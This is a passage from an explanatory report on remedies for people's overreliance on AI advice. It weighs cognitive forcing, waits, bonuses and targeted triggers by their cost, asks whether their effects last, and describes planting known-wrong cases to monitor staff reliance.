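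The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, with a bias of about 1.16, where zero is neutral. The hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from them. Recommendations lowered the bias by about 0.2, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, the 0.34 drop would raise the share of real themes reported from about 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes reported as present from about 5% to 9%.

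This shift moved people towards neutral, so they would have found more of the real themes, though Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". The shift could be an advantage where missing a case is worse than a false alarm, as in screening for a treatable disease.

Withholding the verdict raised accuracy in the fact-checking study but not in the word puzzles. This may be because the quotations shown in place of the verdict gave people facts from the web that they might not have found themselves, while in the puzzles all 16 words were already on the screen.

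## Working out what a remedy costs and where to apply it

A remedy can reduce overreliance and still not be worth using. An organisation has at least six drawbacks to weigh, and the experiments above provide some data on each.

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Exploring the evidence took Benk and Miller's participants about 20 seconds longer per decision than using a plain recommendation |
| Lost benefit from good advice | Forcing may have cost people right answers in the 2021 meal experiment where the AI was right |
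| Mental effort | Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus raised mental load |
| Dislike and abandonment | People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice |
| Bonus money | Shaw and Nave's rewards cost about 92 cents per additional right answer |
| Unequal benefit between users | In the psychiatric experiment, forcing failed most among people low in need for cognition |

Abandonment is the hardest of these to measure, because paid participants have a reason to finish even if they dislike the design. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate some friction, but says users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The article gives no figures. Doing nothing may also drive people away. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu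 (2024) warn in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers, that people who start with a mistaken idea of what a system can do may lose trust in it and stop using it.

Even changing the wording of an AI's answers may slow people down. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people overrelied less on an AI that began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though they may also have taken longer over the task.

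### What a 30-second wait costs

Suppose the AI is wrong in 25 of 100 cases. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice by 16 percentage points. With the same reduction here, people would accept four fewer wrong suggestions (25 × 0.16). A 30-second wait on every case would take 50 minutes in total, or 12.5 minutes for each wrong suggestion they no longer accept. If the AI were wrong in only five cases, people would accept 0.8 fewer wrong suggestions on average, and the wait would take 62.5 minutes for each.

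**minutes per wrong suggestion avoided = minutes of waiting per case ÷ (share of advice that is wrong × fall in agreement with it)**

The 16 points are an average of three designs, only one of which used the wait, so the wait alone may have done better or worse.

Whether the price is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake does. At £24 an hour, 12.5 minutes of a worker's time costs £5 and 62.5 minutes costs £25. Either amount could be worth paying to prevent a wrong diagnosis but too much to prevent a wrongly sorted email. These figures overstate the cost if people would have spent some of the 30 seconds thinking anyway.

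The 50-minute figure also leaves out the good advice that people would reject, which may matter more than the time. In the meal experiment, accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and possibly fell by about 5 where it was right. At those rates, if 25 of 100 suggestions were wrong, the 50 minutes would yield a net gain of only about one right answer. If five were wrong, people would gain about one right answer and lose almost five.

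### Applying the remedy to fewer cases

An organisation can reduce these costs by applying the remedy only where it is most likely to help. It could do so when the AI is unsure, when the stakes are high or when the person tends to defer to the AI. Avoiding an error is worth more when the stakes are high, although errors are no easier to find.

Suppose a trigger selects 20% of the cases, and these contain 80% of the AI's errors. The table shows the same calculation for this trigger, assuming that people respond to the wait as before in the selected cases and behave normally in the others.

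| Per 100 cases | 25 wrong, wait on all | 25 wrong, wait on 20 | 5 wrong, wait on all | 5 wrong, wait on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of waiting | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong suggestions avoided | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Minutes per wrong suggestion avoided | 12.5 | 3.1 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| Change in right answers | +1 | +3.8 | −3.8 | About 0 |

The trigger keeps four-fifths of the benefit with a fifth of the waiting, so avoiding each wrong suggestion takes a quarter as much time. It also leaves most of the good advice unaffected.

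With 25 errors, though, this trigger would have to be perfect, because all 20 selected cases would be wrong. Anyone with such a trigger should hide the AI's answer in those cases instead of making people wait for it. With five errors, four of the 20 would be wrong. Most of the advice would still be worth having, so it makes sense to show it and ask people to take care.

Targeting may also keep a warning noticeable. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes a survey in which people rated how much disclaimers influenced them. For AI-generated information, a banner at the top of the page scored 3.11, compared with 3.12 where there was no disclaimer. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. Adding a disclaimer to every answer is very easy, but on this evidence it may have almost no effect.

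### Triggers that pick out cases

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested software that chose the kind of help to give in each case. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from past records which action works best in each situation. They first had 142 people choose the better of two exercise plans for fictitious clients, and randomly varied the form of help. People got no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

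The program learned from these records which form of help led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the person's need for cognition, their knowledge of the task and of the topic, the topic itself, and a signal of whether the AI was likely to be right.

The researchers then tested the program on 316 new people and again on 964. In both experiments, people were more accurate when the program chose their type of help than when they always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger one, they also did better than people who got a random mixture, so variety alone was not the cause. In the first experiment, the AI was right 71% of the time, and one group beat it, people high in need for cognition, at 75%. In the second, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the one group that beat it was people low in need for cognition, at 77%. The researchers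 report both leads as significant, but each is only about four points, and the published standard errors are three points.

The main weakness is that the signal of the AI's uncertainty was actually whether the AI was right, so the program learned mainly to withhold help where the AI was wrong. Because each question had only two options, software with this information could have recommended the other option whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time. The researchers acknowledge that this signal is unrealistic. Their experiments show that withholding bad advice helps, but they don't show that a working product could identify which advice to withhold.

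The records also suggest why one design can affect people unequally. When the AI's suggestion was behind a button, people high in need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people low in it. For many people in the second group, a request button is therefore like having no AI, so they miss its good advice as well as its bad advice.

An earlier experiment shows how much less a realistic trigger helps than one with perfect information. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a program to advise people on the risk that defendants would reoffend, but only when the advice was likely to be useful given the person's own first answer. People who got this selective advice predicted better than people who got advice on every case after answering, and about as well as the algorithm alone. Another group, whose advice came from a trigger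 with perfect information, beat the algorithm by a wide margin.

Once the doubtful cases are found, the remedy still has to work on them. Xu and colleagues sent people the 122 test questions on which their model was least confident, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two most likely answers improved people's accuracy only on the 46 questions the model got right. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For cases that a trigger marks as doubtful, hiding the model's answer may therefore work better than showing it.

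The trigger also has to match the kind of error that matters. Passi and colleagues describe two ways of highlighting doubtful parts of AI-written code. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability did not help programmers, but highlighting the parts they were most likely to need to change helped them finish faster and write code that passed more tests.

### Triggers that pick out people

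Some people overrely more than others, and Swaroop and colleagues found this tendency fairly stable. How much a person overrelied in the first half of a session predicted how much they would in the second. In an exploratory analysis, they suggest slowing down the people who overrely most by having them answer first. An employer could identify these people by planting test cases with known answers, but a test with only a handful of wrong suggestions per person would misclassify many of them.

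Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested a remedy aimed at people who knew more than the AI. Their 100 participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click to see a language model's answer. For some participants, a second button appeared in any subject where they had beaten the model on a five-question quiz. It asked them to confirm that they wanted to see the model's answer and compared their estimated score with the model's.

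People with this friction looked at the model's answers less, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This result is weaker than it may seem, because if people who know more than the AI had been overrelying on it, consulting it less should have made them more accurate. Collins and colleagues recorded only final answers, so they could not tell whether people had needed the help.

A five-question quiz is also a crude trigger. Someone who is right 60% of the time will get at least four questions right about one time in three, and would then appear more accurate than an AI that is right 70% of the time. The interface would discourage that person from using the more accurate AI.

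Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead targeted moments when a person trusted the AI too much. Participants answered each of 30 questions alone and then again with the AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses after reporting high trust, compared with 8% after reporting lower trust.

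When trust rose above 8, the researchers either showed a reason why the AI might be wrong or blocked the final answer for 10 seconds. Both reduced overreliance at those moments. In one test with a real language model, reasons for doubt reduced how often people switched to its wrong answers from 56.4% to 42.4%. Another group saw reasons for doubt on every question and benefited less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. No group had to pause on every question, so the experiment does not show that a targeted pause works better than a constant one.

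These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people and partly compare different people. A remedy that makes people doubt the AI can also change who later reports high trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be alike.

The larger obstacle is that few workplaces could ask staff after every case how much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers. The best scored about 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of high-trust moments a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A trigger with that score might miss half of the high-trust moments, and half of its alarms might be false.

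### When the AI is confidently wrong

A trigger based on the AI's confidence misses the errors that the AI makes confidently. People are probably least careful with these errors too. *Learning to Trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took an AI's confidence at face value, following its advice when confidence was high and rejecting it when confidence was low.

In the example with five errors, suppose the AI is so overconfident that the 20% of cases where it is least confident contain only 20% of its errors. The trigger is then no better than choosing cases at random. It again takes 62.5 minutes to avoid each wrong suggestion, and the remedy avoids only a fifth as many as a wait on every case would.

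Before relying on such a trigger, an organisation can test it on past cases with known answers to see how many of the AI's errors it would have caught. It can also add triggers that don't depend on the AI's confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason used the person's trust to trigger reasons for doubt, which reduced overreliance even when the AI overstated its confidence. High stakes can also be a trigger, since a large payment or a dangerous drug deserves a check however confident the AI is.

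### When people read silence as approval

If some advice carries a warning, people may assume that the rest is safe. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights dubious passages in online text, calls this the implied truth effect, in which content without a warning seems more accurate than it is. One of the tool's users worried that people would assume unmarked passages were fine.

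Let *q* be the share of the AI's errors that the trigger catches, *w* the fall in acceptance of those errors and *r* the rise in acceptance of the errors it misses. Targeting reduces overreliance only if q × w is greater than (1 − q) × r. With the 16-point fall from the meal experiment, the benefit disappears when *r* reaches these values:

| Share of errors the trigger catches | Rise in acceptance of missed errors that cancels the benefit |
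|---|---|
| 80% | 64 points |
| 50% | 16 points |
| 30% | 6.9 points |
| 20% | 4 points |

In the meal experiment, people who saw advice at once already agreed with 64% of wrong suggestions, so that rate cannot rise by another 64 points. A good trigger can therefore still reduce overreliance despite this effect, but a poor one could easily increase it.

Most evidence for the effect comes from studies of things other than AI advice. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which tested labels on AI-generated images, found that people who saw labels on some images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabelled images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled ones. Altay and Gilardi, who studied AI labels on headlines, found no such spillover to unlabelled content.

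Showing advice selectively can have a similar effect. Swaroop and colleagues found that, without a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who saw it first on every puzzle. With a timer, there was no significant difference.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that people's response to an AI withholding advice depends on how expert they think they are. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people each made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions, after telling people that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The other group got advice every time. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

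| | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, people who rated themselves most expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Accepted advice, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), people who rated themselves most expert | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The drop from 73.4% to 68.1% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of people was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts tire of weighing advice against their own view, and that withholding some of the advice gives them relief. But they estimate that this relief explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-point rise. They found no sign that the self-rated experts had become more confident in the AI's advice.

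All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was harmless and sometimes useful. If an AI withheld its doubtful answers but still made confident mistakes, the same rise in acceptance could lead people to accept more of those mistakes.

Targeting can also make people too suspicious of the rest of the advice. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, nobody had the extra button for biology, because nobody had beaten the model on that part of the quiz. People in the friction group still looked at fewer of its biology answers, perhaps because the reminders in other subjects led them to conclude that the model was poor at everything. Since the spillover can go in either direction, an organisation testing a targeted remedy needs to measure how often people accept right and wrong advice in both the cases it targets and the cases it leaves alone.

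## Checking whether the effect lasts

An employee who works with an AI every day will see thousands of its answers in a year, but most experiments show people only a few dozen. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 recent trials that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. The median trial had each person make 28 decisions, and only 51 trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended. These trials tested AI advice, not remedies for overreliance, but a remedy's effect could also change over time.

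People may get better at the task, or learn where the AI tends to fail. They may also stop checking after a long run of good advice, or get so used to the remedy that they click through it without thinking. Each of these would leave a different pattern in the data:

| What changes | Accuracy without AI | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn the task | Rises | Less | As much or more | They improve on most kinds of case |
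| People learn the AI's errors | Steady | Less | About as much | They improve only on familiar kinds of error |
| People grow complacent | Steady | More | More | It also happens to people without the remedy |
| People click through the remedy | Steady | Returns to the old rate | Returns to the old rate | It happens only with the remedy, and they spend less time on the extra step |

Accepting more advice after a run of good advice can be reasonable rather than complacent, because the run is evidence that the AI is accurate. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, compared with 1% for an AI that is right 80% of the time. A fall in signal detection sensitivity would be worrying, because it would mean that people no longer notice mistakes they used to catch.

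Habits can shift even within a session. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme during the last ten trials than during the first ten, though only the first ten included feedback.

### Fact-checkers with more practice

Jain and colleagues ran a later wave of their fact-checking study with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice at this and similar tasks. Four experiments had an average of 471 participants each. People working without AI got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

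On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the results were:

| What people saw | Earlier wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No detectable gain over unaided people |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | About 69% | 70.0% |

The 69% is a rough estimate from the published results. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, although a gain of a few points is still possible. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence to the quotations now lowered accuracy by four points. When only the verdict was added, the drop could have been due to chance.

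Unaided people had improved by about seven points, while people who saw everything did about as well as before. Practice may have improved people's judgement, but the AI's often mistaken verdicts offset the gain for those who saw them. The comparison doesn't show whether people had become more or less willing to accept wrong advice.

Jain and colleagues did not assign experience at random. Less accurate people may have left the pool, for example, which would raise average accuracy without anyone learning. They also didn't test bonuses or cognitive forcing in this wave, so their results show that a helpful display can stop helping, but not that a bonus or a wait would also stop helping.

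### Whether people learn from the AI's help

Making people stop and think helps little if they no longer have the skill to find the AI's mistakes. It therefore matters whether working with an AI strengthens or weakens that skill.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each fact, for instance that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with some form of help and the third without help again. The AI was always right.

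The table gives improvement over the first question as a share of the possible improvement, so 0.34 means people closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. The three AI designs come from separate experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people, and the ranges cover all three.

| Help with the second question | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
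| Answer first, then AI recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, told whether the answer was right | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI, told whether it was right and why | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

All three AI designs helped people while they were using them, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than just being told whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new people and got the same result. They suggest that people learned more because they had to think about the explanation to work out which meal it favoured.

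Answering before seeing the AI's advice produced no extra learning, so this design may not keep staff skilled. Gajos and Mamykina suggest it may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know, without making them take in what the AI tells them.

People high in need for cognition learned more from the explanation-only design than people low in it (0.39 compared with 0.26). The first experiment took a median of six minutes, and the researchers measured only immediate learning. Because the AI made no mistakes, the experiments don't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation.

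*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead uses explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made.

Later studies of ordinary AI help often find that people do better with it but no better, or worse, once it is gone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial of about 1,000 high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with access did 48% better in practice than those without, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI solved fewer problems and skipped more. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect may have been brief.

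People may not notice that they have learned little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a board game with an average of 27.3 discs, versus 21.5 for people without it. Those who had AI help showed no reliable advantage when they later played alone, but still rated their own success higher. Employers therefore cannot rely on staff's own reports of whether they have kept their skills.

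Making help harder to get might protect skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for less AI help when it cost more. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something else may have changed between them. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided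 detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### How long the tests of remedies lasted

None of the experiments discussed so far on bonuses, waits or answer-first designs tested whether the remedy still worked on the same people weeks later. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, also concludes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar designs within single sessions. Longer experiments may exist, but they appear to be rare.

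Jain and colleagues' bonus test, in which people could work for up to three hours, seems to be the longest of the experiments with a reported length. The 2021 meal experiment took about 15 minutes.

De Jong describes longer studies of trust and learning. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, for example, logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system even though they knew it was imperfect. Such studies show that people's attitudes change over time, but none of them tested a remedy for overreliance.

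Even less is known about what happens when a remedy ends. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people used more of the AI's text on tasks without the forcing step. This may not be a rebound, because the tasks came in random order within a 30-minute session, and some tasks without the step may have come before any with it. De Jong also raises the possibility that people come to depend on prompts to reflect, in which case they may stop reflecting when the prompts disappear.

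The two explanations of overreliance suggest that some remedies should last longer than others. In the effort model, a bonus works for as long as people value the money more than the effort it takes to earn it. A wait or a question that interrupts a habit could stop working once people respond to it out of habit too. No experiment has compared how quickly bonuses, waits and questions lose their effect.

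Research on other kinds of interruption suggests that the effect could fade with repetition. De Jong points to security warnings, which people start to dismiss automatically after seeing many of them. Wang and Baiocchi cite research on alert fatigue in medicine, where clinicians come to ignore a system's alerts, even correct ones. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, warns that users may gradually ignore a fixed interruption as its novelty fades, but does not test this.

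These are only analogies. A person can close a security warning with one click, but someone who has to answer before seeing the AI's advice must at least enter something. Habituation would probably show up there as careless first answers. An organisation can look for it by checking whether those answers become faster and less accurate over the months.

### Planting cases with known wrong advice

An organisation can test whether a remedy is still working by planting cases where it knows the AI's advice is wrong. It measures how often people accept that advice before the remedy starts, soon afterwards and again some weeks later. If acceptance falls from 60% to 45% in the first month but later returns to 60%, the remedy has stopped working.

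The number of answers needed to detect that return depends on the two rates and the gap between them. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number in each period is about:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40] ÷ 0.15² = 170**

This is the number of independent answers. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the number of people needed is:

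| Planted cases per person in each period | Different people in each period | Same people in both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 in each | 136 |
| 5 | 62 in each | 28 |
| 10 | 48 in each | 14 |

Following the same people requires fewer participants because each person's usual level of acceptance cancels out. The last column assumes that everyone's acceptance changes by the same amount. If some people slip back a lot and others not at all, the number needed is between those in the two columns.

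Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 45% to 50% would take about 1,560 independent answers in each period, so a team of 28 people could miss a slow decline for months.

Planting five cases a month need not distort the work. A worker who handles 800 cases a month with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time already sees about 40 mistakes, and five more would raise the error rate to only 5.6%. Someone has to intercept the planted answers before anyone acts on them, particularly in medicine.

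The planted mistakes should come from the AI's own past errors where possible, since invented ones may be easier to notice. They should also be equally hard to spot in each period. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. If the later cases contained smaller errors, the remedy's effect would seem to have faded even if it had not. Randomly assigning cases to periods makes this less likely.

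The check should record people's final answers as well as whether they noticed the mistake. The *EduPanel* experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct AI ratings, but they revised their own ratings about equally often in both cases (21% and 17%). Asking only whether they agreed with the AI would not have shown how often they revised their ratings.

Three further measurements help to explain a change:

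- how often people accept advice known to be right, in case underreliance has grown
- how accurate people are on a few cases without AI, which shows whether their own skill has changed
- how long they spend on the step that the remedy adds

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If nothing has changed, each monthly comparison with the first month has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise. Over 12 comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 26%. The organisation can reduce this risk by choosing in advance which month's comparison it will act on, or by repeating the check before it acts on a rise.

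A before-and-after comparison cannot tell whether the remedy wore off or something else changed, such as the AI or the workload. Wang and Baiocchi's solution, which they designed for trials of AI advice, is to have people start and stop at different times, chosen at random. The same plan works for a remedy. Here are invented results for the third month:

| Group | Wrong advice accepted in month three |
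|---|---|
| Never had the remedy | 60% |
| Started it this month | 45% |
| Have had it since month one | 55% |
| Had it for two months, then stopped | 50% |

The remedy still reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points among people who are new to it, so changes in the AI or the workload have not made it useless. Among people who have had it since the start, the reduction is five points, so ten points of the effect have worn off. Acceptance is still ten points lower among people who stopped using it than among people who never had it. In this example, the organisation might do better to use the remedy for short periods than permanently.

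Detecting the 15-point difference between newcomers and people who never had the remedy would take about 62 people in each group, with five planted cases per person. Detecting the ten-point differences would take more than twice as many people. An organisation too small for this can still follow the same people over time and switch the remedy off for a randomly chosen half of them after a few months. If acceptance of wrong advice stays low in that half, the organisation may be able to drop the remedy and save the time it takes.
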